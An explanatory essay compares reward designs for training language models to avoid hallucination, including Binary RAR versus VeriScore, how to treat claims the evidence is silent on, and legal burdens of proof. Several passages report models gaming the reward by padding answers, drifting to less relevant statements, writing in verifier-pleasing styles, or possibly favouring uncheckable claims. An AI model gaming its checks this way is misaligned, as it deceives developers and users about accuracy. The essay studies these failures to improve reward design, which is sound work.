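With the stronger penalty, Binary RAR did very well in its creators' own tests. The results for Qwen3-8B were:

| | Before training | Binary RAR | VeriScore reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, long answers | 61.9% | 37.5% | 40.6% |
| Hallucination rate, short answers | 60.6% | 27.6% | 42.3% |
| AlpacaEval win rate | 54.7% | 53.9% | 42.2% |
| Average of ten ability tests | 61.6 | 62.2 | 59.6 |

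For long answers, the hallucination rate is the share of claims that the evidence doesn't support, so claims that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts count as errors. For short answers, it is the share of questions that the model gets wrong, and abstaining doesn't count as wrong. AlpacaEval uses open-ended requests and measures how often a judge model prefers the model's answers, with a correction for length. It is one of the ten ability tests, which cover instruction following, knowledge, reasoning and coding.

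The lead over VeriScore on long answers is small and comes almost entirely from the biographies, where the rates were 45.8% and 51.7%. On a second set of questions, about people, places and other real entities, the rates were nearly equal, at 29.2% and 29.5%. It is still surprising that a model that was not penalised for unsupported claims during training did slightly better on a test of support than a model trained to make supported claims.

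The gap is much larger on short answers, mainly because of abstention. On PopQA, a set of questions about more and less well-known subjects, the model trained with Binary RAR abstained 55.2% of the time. When it did answer, it was right 40.2% of the time, compared with 22.3% before training. The abstentions lowered the share of all questions it answered correctly from about 20% to 18%. When it had to answer every question, its accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 20.2% before training, so training had not made it less able to answer correctly.

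Part of this gap follows from how the two rewards treat "I don't know". The evidence can't contradict an answer that makes no claims, so Binary RAR gives it full reward. Under the published VeriScore formula, the same answer scores zero for precision because it has no supported claims. The experiment doesn't show how a support reward would perform if it also gave credit for abstaining.

The smaller Qwen3-4B showed the same pattern. Its hallucination rate on long answers fell from 66.2% to 37.7% with Binary RAR and to 46.9% with VeriScore. Its AlpacaEval score rose from 41.7% to 43.0% with Binary RAR and fell to 38.4% with VeriScore.

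### The criterion or the all-or-nothing score?

These results do not by themselves show that consistency is a better criterion than support, because the Binary RAR and VeriScore runs also differed in other ways. Binary RAR scores the answer as a whole and gives no partial credit. Training typically ran for 2,000 steps, but the researchers stopped the VeriScore runs at 1,000 because the model's other abilities were getting worse.

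They also tested some intermediate designs. The one that comes closest to testing the criterion alone is "conflict-only VeriScore", which keeps VeriScore's separate verdict on each claim but rewards the share of claims that the evidence doesn't contradict. This changes only *v* in the formula for a single claim, from 0 to 1. The model exploited this reward too, by making correct statements that were less relevant to the request, and its AlpacaEval score fell.

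Another variant kept the support criterion but gave a reward of 1 to any answer with a VeriScore of at least 0.5 and 0 to the rest. This reward was still sensitive to style and made the answers less useful. In a third variant, Binary RAR's verifier rated each whole answer from 0 to 10, and the model learned to write in styles that the verifier rated highly. Of the designs tested, only whole-answer checking with a strict reward of 0 or 1 kept the answers useful.

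Partial credit rewards padding here too. If the evidence contradicts one of an answer's ten claims, conflict-only VeriScore gives the answer 0.90. Adding ten safe generalities raises the score to 0.95, even though the error is still there. Binary RAR gives the answer 0 with or without the generalities, so the model can improve its score only by removing or correcting the error.

So the all-or-nothing score seems to have done more to prevent padding than the consistency criterion did. But a developer can't easily combine such a score with a support criterion. At the rates that Saeed and Razniewski measured for GPT-5-mini, and assuming that the verdicts on claims are independent, an answer with ten claims would avoid contradiction 89% of the time, but all ten claims would have support only 2% of the time. If the score required support, every answer would earn 0 in about five out of six groups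 of eight, and the model would learn nothing from those groups. The threshold of 0.5 avoids this problem, but it gives full reward to an answer in which half the claims lack support. The all-or-nothing score is practical largely because the consistency criterion accepts claims that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts.

### A second team's results

*Only Say What You Know* used both Binary RAR and the VeriScore reward as baselines for a method of its own, and found much smaller effects. These are its averages over five sets of prompts, again for Qwen3-8B:

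| | Before training | Binary RAR | VeriScore reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 60.2 | 62.7 | 60.3 |
| Recall | 79.4 | 76.2 | 78.0 |
| F1 | 65.6 | 65.8 | 65.2 |

Binary RAR made the answers slightly more precise but slightly less complete, and the two effects almost cancelled out. But on biographies, where its creators saw the largest improvement in long answers, precision fell from 30.7 to 29.6.

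Llama-3.1-8B improved more, with its average F1 rising from 61.5 to 68.1 under Binary RAR. Its precision hardly moved, but its recall rose from 67.7 to 81.0, so it improved by making more supported claims rather than by leaving out doubtful ones. The VeriScore reward had nearly the same effect. For each of the five models in the study, the final F1 scores under the two rewards were within 0.7 points of each other.

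These results suggest that the large advantage over VeriScore depends on the training setup, and that switching from support to consistency won't produce it by itself. They don't refute the original results, because the study doesn't report the β or the number of training steps for either baseline, and the original experiments showed that β matters a lot. Researchers also have less reason to tune a baseline carefully than to tune their own method.

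Neither set of results is strong evidence about subjects on which the web has little information. Chen, Asai and colleagues removed requests with fewer than three reliable documents, so their model seldom trained on such subjects. Keeping those requests would have taught it little, because all eight answers to each would usually have received a reward of 1. The drop in unsupported claims suggests that the caution the model learned elsewhere carries over to some claims that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts. That could change with much longer training, if the model learned which topics the verifier can't check and shifted its answers towards them.

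## What it means when the evidence is silent

Historians have searched tombstones, accounts of military campaigns and other sources for a Roman soldier decorated after his death and found none. In *Presumption, Burden of Proof and Lack of Evidence*, Walton (2008) argues that they can reasonably conclude that the Romans didn't give posthumous decorations, provided they drop the conclusion if a counterexample turns up. But the absence of a food from a soldier's tombstone doesn't show that he disliked it, because tombstones rarely mention what soldiers liked to eat.

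When the corpus neither supports nor contradicts a claim, a support criterion gives the claim the same reward as a contradicted one, and a consistency criterion gives it the same reward as a supported one. Neither criterion adjusts for how likely the corpus was to support the claim if it were true, or to contradict it if it were false.

### The argument from ignorance

Logic textbooks traditionally classify reasoning from missing evidence as a fallacy, the argument from ignorance. A standard example is that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, argued that the textbook examples are weak arguments rather than unsound ones. The ghost argument is weak because we have no good test for ghosts and little reason to think they exist. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We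 Be by Negative Evidence?*, compare it with an argument that seems acceptable, that a drug is safe because nobody has found any side effects.

Walton's best-known example of a strong argument from missing evidence is a railway timetable. If the timetable for a train from London to Newcastle doesn't list Hatfield, a passenger can conclude that the train doesn't stop there, because timetables list every stop. Computer scientists call this the closed-world assumption, under which a program treats as false anything it can't prove from its database. An encyclopedia doesn't satisfy the assumption. *Reasoning about knowledge using defeasible logic* treats it as common sense that a body of knowledge can lack many true claims and include some claims that later turn out to be false.

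Completeness is also a matter of degree. Hahn and colleagues imagine asking the organiser of a staff picnic whether Smith is coming, and being told that Smith hasn't said he isn't coming. This means very little if nobody has replied to the invitation yet, but if everybody has replied, it means Smith is coming.

The picnic inference goes from "nobody denies it" to "it is true". Treating every claim that passes a consistency criterion as true requires the same reasoning. *Conceptualizing Fallacies* (2002) concludes that arguments of this kind would all be fallacious under Walton's test of whether evidence would have turned up if the claim were true. Students in an experiment by Hahn and colleagues were less strict, giving such arguments an average of 3.4 on a scale from 0 to 10. But they gave an average of 6.2 to the argument that a book must be on the library shelf because the catalogue doesn't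 show that it isn't, and only 4.0 to the argument that the book isn't there because the catalogue doesn't show that it is. These ratings are only intuitions, but they make sense if a catalogue is better at recording which books are out than which are in.

### Bayes' rule for silent claims

Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Damned by Faint Praise*, apply Bayes' rule to a source that can answer yes, no or nothing. We can adapt their approach to the coverage rate *s* and the detection rate *d*. Let *p* be the prior probability that a claim is true, before anyone checks it. To keep the formula simple, suppose the verifier never finds a true claim contradicted or a false claim supported. A true claim then ends up silent with probability 1 − *s*, and a false claim with probability 1 − *d*. Bayes' rule gives

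P(true | silent) = *p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)]

The numerator is the share of all claims that are both true and silent, and the denominator is the share that are silent. Dividing the probability of truth by the probability of falsehood makes the effect of silence easier to see:

P(true | silent) / P(false | silent) = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *s*)/(1 − *d*)

The first factor is the odds before checking. The second is less than 1 exactly when *s* is greater than *d*. Silence therefore makes a claim less likely to be true if checking confirms truths more often than it catches falsehoods, and more likely if the opposite holds.

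Suppose that 70 out of 100 claims are true and that the verifier catches half of the false ones. The result depends heavily on coverage:

| | *s* = 0.9 | *s* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| True, supported | 63 | 21 |
| True, silent | 7 | 49 |
| False, silent | 15 | 15 |
| False, contradicted | 15 | 15 |
| Share of silent claims that are true | 32% | 77% |

With good coverage, a claim on which the evidence is silent is more likely to be false than true. But if coverage is poor, such a claim is slightly more likely to be true than an unchecked claim, because checking has removed half of the falsehoods and fewer of the truths. In the earlier invented example of 100 claims, the formula gives 63%, while the actual figure is 67%. They differ because the formula counts the verifier's five outright mistakes as silent.

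Harris and colleagues tested the idea on 95 students, who rated James, an applicant for a mathematics degree. His rating fell when his maths teacher gave the only reference and mentioned only that he was punctual and tried to look smart. The same words from a tutor who met him once a term made no reliable difference. The tutor might not have known whether James was good at maths, but the teacher would have known and would presumably have said so, which means the teacher has a high *s* in the terms used here.

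The formula also separates the effect of the search from the effect of the prior. Walton describes two missing people. One vanished from a city five years ago and could easily be alive, so a declaration of death would rest on a legal presumption. The other is a hiker who vanished in mountains where nobody lost has ever survived a week. Neither has left any sign of survival, but the hiker's chance of being alive was far lower to begin with. Likewise, a language model's claim about a famous battle shouldn't start with the same *p* as its claim about a minor official's birthday, even if the evidence is silent on both.

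### Unsupported is not the same as silent

If someone looks for evidence that is more likely to exist when a hypothesis is true than when it is false, failing to find it lowers the probability of the hypothesis. Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, shows that the popular motto "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is therefore usually wrong. Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, quoted the motto when inspectors had found no weapons of mass destruction in Iraq.

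Stephens's proof is consistent with the case in which silence raised the probability from 70% to 77%. He allows only two outcomes, finding the evidence or not finding it, so his "not found" includes contradicted claims. In the second column of the table, 79 claims lack support and 49 of them, or 62%, are true, which is below 70%, as his proof requires. The figure rises to 77% when the 15 contradicted claims are excluded. Lack of support counts against a claim whenever true claims are more likely than false ones to be supported, but silence can count for or against it.

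Stephens's proof also requires a search that could have found the evidence. Someone who sees no bear tracks outside a cabin learns nothing from this if they never looked, or if a friend covered up the tracks. Similarly, if the passages that Binary RAR's verifier reads for a biography never mention the subject's brother, *s* and *d* are both close to zero for a claim about him, so silence barely changes the claim's probability.

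The rates also depend on the type of claim. For *What Makes Medical Claims (Un)Verifiable?* (Wührl, Menchaca Resendiz and colleagues, 2024), two annotators checked 1,448 medical claims from Twitter against PubMed, a database of biomedical articles, and found no evidence either way for 30.9% of them. Evidence was especially hard to find for negative claims, such as the claim that a treatment does not cause a condition. A single coverage rate for the whole corpus would therefore count missing evidence too heavily against negative claims and too lightly against positive ones.

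Some claims went unverified because the search was limited. If the first results didn't help, the annotators had three minutes to refine their query before they labelled a claim unverifiable. They were fairly or very confident that evidence existed for about a fifth of the unverifiable claims, and that it didn't exist for about a quarter. They couldn't tell for the rest.

### Silence in LLMpedia

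Saeed and Razniewski offer the best data on how silence varies with the subject. They had GPT-5-mini write an article about the American engineer Vannevar Bush, then articles on the subjects it linked to, and so on for six steps. From each sampled article they took up to ten claims and checked them against the subject's Wikipedia page, if there was one:

| Steps from Vannevar Bush | Sampled subjects with a page | Supported | Silent | Contradicted |
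|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 94.0% | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 184 of 200 | 84.6% | 14.4% | 1.1% |
| 4 | 134 of 200 | 72.6% | 26.0% | 1.4% |
| 6 | 102 of 200 | 56.0% | 43.0% | 1.0% |
| Random sample | 567 of 1,000 | 68.4% | 30.5% | 1.2% |

Their September 2026 sequel, which presents the encyclopedia as a website, highlights the fall in support from 94.0% to 56.0%. The first figure comes from only ten subjects, but the decline continues through the larger samples. Contradictions never rose above 2%.

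The sequel's abstract describes the claims that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts as "long-tail knowledge or plausible hallucination" and says the evidence can't distinguish the two. Later, though, Saeed and Razniewski write that the model doesn't produce more falsehoods as it moves away from the start, and that outside evidence can't cover the knowledge it has. The original study likewise attributes the low support rate to coverage rather than hallucination.

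The numbers don't establish this. Leaving mistaken verdicts aside, the supported share equals *p* × *s*, and the contradicted share equals (1 − *p*) × *d*. That gives two equations with three unknowns, and very different values fit the random sample equally well:

| If this share of all claims is true | Coverage rate *s* | Detection rate *d* | Share of silent claims that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
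| 98.8% | 69% | 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 76% | 12% | 71% |
| 80% | 86% | 6% | 38% |
| 70% | 98% | 4% | 5% |

A low contradiction rate can mean that the model makes few false claims or that the check catches few of them. Wikipedia supports 98.3% of the claims it settles (68.4 out of 69.6). If the model's claims overall are less accurate than that, the claims on which Wikipedia is silent must be less accurate still, so silence counts against a claim. Many of those claims could still be true, as the second row of the table shows.

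The change with distance is ambiguous in the same way. A flat contradiction rate would mean a flat share of false claims only if the detection rate stayed constant. But more obscure subjects probably have shorter Wikipedia pages, which contradict fewer false claims as well as supporting fewer true ones. Suppose 5% of claims are false two steps from the start and the check catches 22% of them, while at six steps 20% are false and the check catches 5%. The contradiction rate would be about 1% at both distances, even though the error rate had quadrupled.

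A smaller trial, which Saeed and Razniewski ran to choose their settings, suggests that detection does fall where Wikipedia says less. The trial produced 5,000 articles per setting, of which they checked 500. With the settings later used for the full encyclopedia, Wikipedia was silent on only 6.0% of claims but contradicted 4.5%, nearly four times the rate in the random sample. If the detection rate were the same in both, the model would be much less accurate on the well-documented subjects in the trial than on subjects in general. It seems more likely that fuller pages exposed more of its errors. The two runs weren't designed for this comparison, so this is weak evidence.

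The definition of a contradiction also keeps detection low, because it requires a statement that conflicts with the claim. This requirement is sensible, since otherwise true claims missing from Wikipedia would count as errors. But the evidence will usually be silent on an invented detail. If a model invents a prize, for example, the person's page is unlikely to say that they didn't win it.

Better evidence can sometimes settle claims on which the first source was silent. In the sequel's example, an article about the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Wikipedia supported four of ten claims and was silent on the other six. A search of vetted websites then supported five of those six. But this is a single example, and the conference is well documented. Across the random sample, web evidence was available for 779 of the 1,000 subjects and was silent on 42.8% of the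 claims, a larger share than Wikipedia was. However, the set of subjects was different, and the verifier read at most three pages per subject.

### What the human audit checked

The human audit in the Saeed and Razniewski study can't be used to determine whether the claims on which the evidence was silent were true either, because the annotator saw the same evidence as the verifier and judged whether the label fitted it. They agreed with 93.9% of the verdicts that the evidence was silent, and with 90.0% of those in a smaller sample based on web evidence.

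The annotator rejected two of the 33 silent verdicts, so the verifier is usually right when it finds Wikipedia silent. But silent claims are about 25 times as common as contradicted ones, so even rare mistakes among them matter. If one of those two claims was contradicted, and the sample is typical, the contradiction rate would rise from 1.2% to about 2.1%. A sample of 33 is too small to rule that out. To find out how many silent claims are true, someone would have to investigate a random sample of them well beyond the original evidence.

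### Two opposite ways to label silence

Many evaluations use only two labels, so claims that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts have to go under one of them. FActScore counts these claims as unsupported, together with contradicted ones. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which tests chatbots on political news, groups them with supported claims instead. Its fact-checkers mark a claim "false" only if evidence clearly contradicts it, and "true" otherwise, even if the claim is ambiguous or a matter of legitimate disagreement. Wilde and colleagues describe this as checking whether evidence supports a claim, but a claim can be marked "true" without any support.

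With this rule, 0.85% of the claims in GPT-5.5's answers were false, compared with 4.30% for Claude Opus 4.7. All the models tested could search the web, so these rates are weak evidence of what the models would get wrong from memory. The rates also aren't comparable with a FActScore error rate, which includes claims that nobody could confirm as well as false ones.

The experts still disagreed when "false" was limited to clear contradictions. Their agreement score was only 0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Most of the disagreement was about how strictly to apply the standard. One claim was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy problem, and the experts could reasonably differ on whether the evidence justified "most". The automated judge was stricter than the experts and marked as false some claims that they had accepted.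 A senior fact-checker reviewed more than 200 of these claims and found that 60% were either real errors or meaningfully ambiguous.

The choice of label can change the apparent trend as well as the score. Between two and six steps from Vannevar Bush, GPT-5-mini's accuracy falls from 84.6% to 56.0% if claims that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts count as errors. If they count as true, it stays at about 99%. If the verdicts are correct, the share of claims that are true lies between these two figures, a range that widens from 14 percentage points at two steps to 43 at six. A developer needs to keep all three labels to report the whole range, because merging two of them leaves only one end of it.

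## Burden of proof in law and argument

Courts regularly have to rule on questions that the evidence doesn't settle. A judge can't answer *non liquet* ("it is not clear"), so legal systems have rules that determine who loses when the evidence is insufficient (Linna and Linna, 2025, *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*). A developer who chooses how to reward claims that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts has to write a similar rule. Lawyers have argued over their rules for much longer, and their reasons for putting the burden on one side or the other are relevant to the choice between support and consistency.

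### A lawsuit over an operation

"Burden of proof" can mean two things, which Gordon, Prakken and Walton (2007) treat separately in *The Carneades Model of Argument and Burden of Proof*. The burden of production is the duty to bring some evidence on an issue. If a party brings none, the judge can rule against it without putting the issue to the jury. The burden of persuasion is the risk of losing an issue if all the evidence presented doesn't convince whoever decides it.

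A malpractice case in Prakken and Sartor's *On modelling burdens and standards of proof in structured argumentation* (2011) can illustrate the burdens of production and persuasion. A patient is injured during an appendix operation, and the doctor must pay compensation if negligence caused the injury. The patient has the burden of production, so if she offers no evidence of negligence, she loses straight away. Suppose she argues that carelessness is the likely explanation because removing an appendix isn't risky. The doctor now has to respond or risk losing, so he points to his good record. The duty to produce evidence has moved to him, but the burden of persuasion is still hers. Gordon and colleagues cite the legal scholar Wigmore for the view that the burden of persuasion never moves.

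The standard of proof sets how convincing the evidence has to be. Prakken and Sartor illustrate this by giving each side's argument a weight between 0 and 1. In a civil case, the party with the burden wins if its argument is even slightly stronger, so 0.7 against 0.3 is enough. In a criminal case, the prosecution's argument has to be stronger by more than 0.8, so 0.95 against 0.05 is enough to convict, but 0.7 against 0.3 is not.

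If the patient's argument and the doctor's both weigh 0.5, the burden of persuasion decides the case. Normally the patient would bear it and get nothing. Italian law puts the burden of persuasion about negligence on the doctor, who would therefore have to pay. A common reason for such rules is that one side has better access to the evidence, and a surgeon usually knows more about an operation than a patient who was under anesthesia.

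The Italian rule creates a presumption of negligence. A presumption is a conclusion that the court accepts unless the other side proves it wrong, so a prosecutor, for example, can't defeat the presumption of innocence just by saying she doubts it.

Calegari and Sartor (2020), in *Burden of Persuasion in Argumentation*, consider a case in which a patient was harmed. Doctors who follow the medical guidelines aren't negligent, but it is uncertain whether this doctor followed them. Without a burden of persuasion, their model leaves everything undecided except the harm. When the burden is on the doctor, she is negligent and liable under the model. They also require every step of an argument meant to meet the burden to be certain, so the doctor would still lose if her proof depended on a witness whose reliability was in doubt.

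The two burdens can fall on different parties. In the murder trial that Gordon and colleagues describe, the accused has to produce some evidence of self-defence, but the prosecution then has to persuade the jury that it wasn't self-defence.

### Who has the burden in training

Requiring claims to be supported puts the burden of persuasion on the speaker, which in training is the model. If claims only have to be consistent with the evidence, the burden falls on the challenger, which in practice is the verifier.

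Who has to produce the evidence is a separate choice. GopherCite had to supply a quotation with every answer, so it had both burdens. A model trained with the VeriScore reward supplies only the claim. The verifier searches for evidence, and the model gets no credit if the search finds none. This is like a court that sends its own clerk to look for the patient's witnesses and rules against her if the clerk gives up early. Under a consistency criterion, the verifier has both burdens, so a poor search helps the model.

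Developers also set a standard of proof, usually in the verifier's instructions. Binary RAR's verifier fails an answer only for a clear contradiction, which is a demanding standard for the challenger. Raising the standard moves doubtful cases from "contradicted" to "silent", where *v* determines their reward. Two developers who both set *v* to 1 could therefore reward the same claim differently if their standards differ.

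The standard also matters when sources disagree. Carneades, the computer model that Gordon and colleagues built, includes three standards, which count only arguments whose premises hold. The weakest, "scintilla of evidence", requires one argument for the claim. "Best argument" requires one that outweighs every argument against the claim. "Dialectical validity" requires that there are no arguments against it. EvidenceRL's grounding score, which keeps only the most extreme result from a patient's file, resembles the "best argument" standard. A diagnosis with one strong report in its favour and a slightly weaker one against it would pass that standard but fail dialectical validity.

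### Advertisers must have evidence first

In the United States, companies need evidence for an advertising claim before they make it. The Federal Trade Commission, which regulates advertising, adopted this rule in its 1972 *Pfizer* decision. Hobbs, a legal adviser who helped draft the decision, recalls that it used a cost-benefit analysis to set a sliding scale for how much evidence a claim needs.

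In its later policy statement, the FTC (1984) explains that an objective claim about a product implies that the company has a reasonable basis for it. Consumers would rely on the claim less if they knew the company had no such basis, so making the claim without a reasonable basis is deceptive. The company can also usually test its product more easily than its customers can, which is another reason for the company to bear the burden of proof.

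How much evidence counts as reasonable depends on the type of claim, the product, the harm a false claim would do, the benefit of a true one, the cost of getting evidence, and what experts in the field think is enough. An advertiser who claims that "tests prove" something must have those tests. For health and safety claims, the FTC's *Notice of Penalty Offenses Concerning Substantiation of Product Claims* requires competent and reliable scientific evidence. A developer could likewise require more evidence for claims about drug doses than for claims about film trivia.

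A company that guesses and turns out to be right has still broken the rule. The FTC may consider later evidence when it decides whether to bring a case or how broad an order to impose, but a company can't use entirely new evidence to make up for what it lacked when it made the claim. A support criterion like VeriScore's is more lenient, because a model that invents a birthplace gets full credit if the search happens to confirm it.

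In another way, the FTC rule is more lenient than a support criterion, because an advertiser can rely on its own unpublished tests, while a model gets credit only for what is already in the corpus.

### Who must prove a damaging statement true or false

Between May 1975 and May 1976, the *Philadelphia Inquirer* published five articles alleging that Maurice Hepps and his chain of beer and snack stores had links to organised crime and used those links to influence the state government. Hepps sued. Pennsylvania courts presumed that a person's reputation was good and therefore that a defamatory statement was false, so the newspaper would have had to prove its articles true. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed this burden by five votes to four in *Philadelphia Newspapers, Inc. v. Hepps* (1986), holding that a person who sues a media defendant over speech of public concern has to prove that the speech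 is false.

Justice O'Connor, writing for the majority, argued that the burden of proof matters only when the evidence is ambiguous, so nobody can know how much of the affected speech is true. Placing the burden on either side will produce some wrong results. If publishers had to prove truth, they would hold back some true stories because they doubted they could prove them in court or feared the expense of trying. The majority preferred to protect true speech and accepted that this would also protect some false speech.

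The support reward has the effect the majority feared, because a model can raise its score by deleting unsupported claims even when they are true. A newspaper might still publish an important true story that it can't prove, but a support reward gives a model no reason to take that risk.

The newspaper had better access to the evidence, which was a reason to put the burden of proof on it instead. Pennsylvania's "shield law" let journalists refuse to name their sources, so Hepps had to disprove allegations without knowing who had made them. The majority acknowledged that this made his burden heavier but didn't think it justified a different rule.

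Justice Stevens, writing for the four dissenters, disputed the claim that nobody could know how much of the speech was true. A private person like Hepps also had to prove that the publisher was at fault, so the new rule would matter only for publishers who had been at least negligent. He thought a significant portion of what such publishers printed was likely to be false. In Bayes' rule, the finding of fault lowers the prior *p*.

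He also warned that a malicious publisher could choose accusations that nobody can check because records are lost, memories have faded, or there were no witnesses. This is a serious problem for a consistency criterion, and in training it can arise without malice. If checkable claims sometimes fail and uncheckable ones always pass, the reward favours the uncheckable ones.

The majority's rule applies only to statements that someone could in principle prove false. In *Milkovich* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a statement on a matter of public concern must be "provable as false" before a media defendant can be liable for it. VeriScore similarly excludes opinions before checking claims.

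English law puts the burden on the publisher. Section 2 of the *Defamation Act 2013* gives defendants a defence if they show that the damaging meaning of their statement is substantially true. The Act doesn't give a reason for putting the burden on them. According to its official notes, the section broadly keeps the earlier law while simplifying it. The traditional reason is the presumption of good reputation that Pennsylvania also used. Stevens's examples add the practical reason that an honest person may have no way to disprove gossip about events long ago.

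If the evidence about the Hepps stores were evenly balanced, the newspaper would win in the United States, but in England it would lose unless it had another defence. The results differ because American courts worry more about losing true reports on public matters, while English law gives more weight to the person a false report would harm. Most claims in a model's answers don't damage anyone's reputation, so the English concern matters little for them, but it matters a great deal when a model accuses a private individual of a crime.

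English law also doesn't require the defendant to prove every word. If a statement makes several accusations, the defence can succeed even if one is unproved, provided it does no serious harm to the person's reputation in light of those proved. VeriScore and Binary RAR are stricter, since one wrong detail can make a whole claim or a whole answer fail.

### Premises, assumptions and exceptions

Both criteria apply one rule to every claim, but the burden can also vary within a single argument. Carneades varies it by dividing premises into three types, which Gordon and colleagues illustrate with a murder trial. The prosecution always needs evidence for an *ordinary premise*, such as that the accused killed someone and did so with malice. The court takes an *assumption*, such as the validity of the murder statute, for granted until someone questions it. An *exception*, such as self-defence, blocks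 the argument only if there is evidence for it.

| Type of premise | No evidence, nobody questions it | No evidence, somebody questions it | Enough evidence for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary premise | Argument fails | Argument fails | Argument stands |
| Assumption | Argument stands | Argument fails | Argument stands |
| Exception | Argument stands | Argument stands | Argument fails |

A support criterion treats every claim as an ordinary premise, which needs support whether or not anyone questions it. A consistency criterion treats the possibility that the claim is false as an exception, which matters only if there is evidence for it. Neither criterion treats any claim as an assumption, which stands until someone questions it and then needs support.

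The type of premise also determines how a question affects an argument. Suppose an expert has testified that a bridge is safe, and someone asks whether the expert is reliable. On the "shifting burden" theory, asking the question suspends the argument until its proponent answers. On the "backup evidence" theory, the argument stands unless the questioner has some evidence that the expert is unreliable. The first theory makes it easy to expose an unsupported claim, but it also lets anyone stall a good argument by asking one question after another.

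Gordon and colleagues apply different theories to different questions, and describe the choice as a matter of policy that depends on the field. They think that merely asking whether the expert is credible or whether the testimony rests on evidence should shift the burden, because experts normally have evidence and can point to it. But someone who alleges that the expert is unreliable, or that other experts disagree, should have to show it. Finding one example of unreliable behaviour is easier than proving there has never been any.

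The dispute resembles the choice between the two training criteria. If a verifier may question any claim without giving a reason, every claim needs support. If it may object only when it has evidence against a claim, claims need only be consistent with the evidence. A developer could also let the verifier question only doubtful claims and require support for those. A model could then say that Paris is in France without citing a source, but would need one for the exact birthday of a minor official. Critics trained to find errors could ask the questions, but they would have to be selective, because questioning everything would bring back the support criterion.

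### When nobody meets the burden

Prakken and Sartor call a burden of proof *default* if failing to meet it leaves the matter open, and *inverted* if failing to meet it establishes the opposite. Suppose the evidence in a malpractice case is balanced. If the patient has a default burden of proving negligence, the court has no proof of negligence, but it doesn't have to conclude that the doctor was careful. If the doctor instead has an inverted burden of proving he was careful, the court must accept that he was negligent.

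One criticism of the Carneades model is that it does not tie the standard of proof to the party that has the burden. If self-defence is acceptable in the model at the end of a murder trial, the accused is treated as having met a burden of persuasion, although the law puts that burden on the prosecution.

In Calegari and Sartor's version of the malpractice case, the doctor loses because she can't prove that she was careful. Their basic method leaves it uncertain whether she also broke the guidelines, while an extended method concludes that she did, so that all the court's findings fit together. The basic method seems safer for factual knowledge, because a rule about who should lose a lawsuit is weak evidence of what happened in the operating theatre.

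Neither training criterion treats a claim as false just because the corpus doesn't address it. Suppose the corpus doesn't mention where an official was born. A support criterion rewards neither "She was born in Lyon" nor "She was not born in Lyon", while a consistency criterion fully rewards both. The burden would be roughly inverted if the developer added a closed-world rule and trained the model to answer "no" whenever the corpus didn't settle a question. That would work for the railway timetable but would teach the model many falsehoods about people the corpus barely covers.

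A reward closer to a default burden of proof would distinguish unproved claims from refuted ones. It would be 1 for a claim the evidence supports, −1 for one it contradicts and 0 for one it neither supports nor contradicts. Abstaining would also earn 0, so the model would gain nothing by making a claim it can't prove and would lose reward by making one the evidence refutes.

### Negligent falsehoods

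In *Truthful AI*, Evans and colleagues propose a standard based on fault. They define a negligent falsehood as a statement that is unacceptably likely to be false, where an AI system could feasibly have recognised this. They meant the standard mainly for certifying systems and judging complaints, but they suggest that developers could also train on it.

Evaluators would have to judge both whether each statement is likely to be false and whether the system was negligent in making it. They could use everything known by the time of the evaluation to judge falsehood, but only the information the system could easily have used when it made the statement to judge negligence. If the developer should have provided more information, the developer would be responsible.

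The test for negligence compares a statement's accuracy with what AI systems in general could have achieved, because judging each system by its own ability would give companies a reason to release weak ones. Evans and colleagues imagine a sales system that claims a hat blocks almost all ultraviolet light, when it blocks only one type, UVB. The claim is negligent if nearly all other sales systems would have described the hat more accurately or said "I don't know". But this comparison fails if all sales systems exaggerate in the same way. Evaluators might then have to build their own system for comparison.

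They also suggest a numerical method. Human evaluators and a group of benchmark AI systems each score the statement for accuracy, and it is negligent only if both scores fall below a threshold, such as 0.5. A statement that scores 0.1 with the evaluators and 0.2 with the benchmark systems is negligent. If the benchmark systems score it at 0.8 instead, the statement is still probably false, but it isn't negligent because the error was hard to spot. A statement that scores 0.9 with the evaluators and 0.2 with the benchmark systems isn't negligent either, so a system isn't penalized for being more accurate than the benchmark systems.

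Unlike both criteria, this standard treats silent claims differently depending on how good the coverage is. In the earlier example with 70 true claims out of 100, a silent claim had a 32% chance of being true when coverage was good and a 77% chance when it was poor. With a threshold of 50%, a system that could have known these figures would be negligent if it stated the claim flatly when coverage was good, but not when it was poor.

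A statement that is more than 50% likely to be true can still be unacceptable if it sounds much more certain than it should. A system can avoid negligence by declining to answer or by saying how unsure it is. On disputed questions, such as how minimum wages affect employment, Evans and colleagues would penalise overconfident answers but allow suitably tentative ones. They acknowledge that this could fill answers with caveats, though they expect users to prefer systems that use fewer. They also acknowledge that tentative wording may not protect some users from skilled deception.

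This standard treats lucky guesses differently from the FTC rule. An advertiser without a reasonable basis for a claim is at fault even if the claim is true, while Evans and colleagues would penalise only statements that are likely to be false, and they suggest reversing a penalty if the statement later turns out to be true. Their standard also demands much more of the verifier, which has to estimate how likely a claim is to be true instead of comparing it with a text. The estimates become unreliable if the system understands the subject better than its evaluators do, a problem for every method of checking knowledge that the evaluators lack.

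### How training differs from a trial

A court has to rule for one side, but a model can say "I don't know" or state how confident it is in an answer, so it doesn't need a burden of proof to decide what to tell the user. The reward needs one because the training algorithm requires a number for every answer, including those that nobody can check. If abstaining earns the same as an unsupported guess, as it does in the first part of the VeriScore reward, the model has no incentive to abstain.

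A trial also has an opponent with a motive to object. Under Dutch civil procedure, which Gordon and colleagues use as an example, the court must accept factual claims that the other party doesn't question. This is reasonable because a defendant who stands to lose money will usually dispute a false claim. But when a model invents a detail about an obscure person during training, nobody loses anything by leaving it unchallenged.

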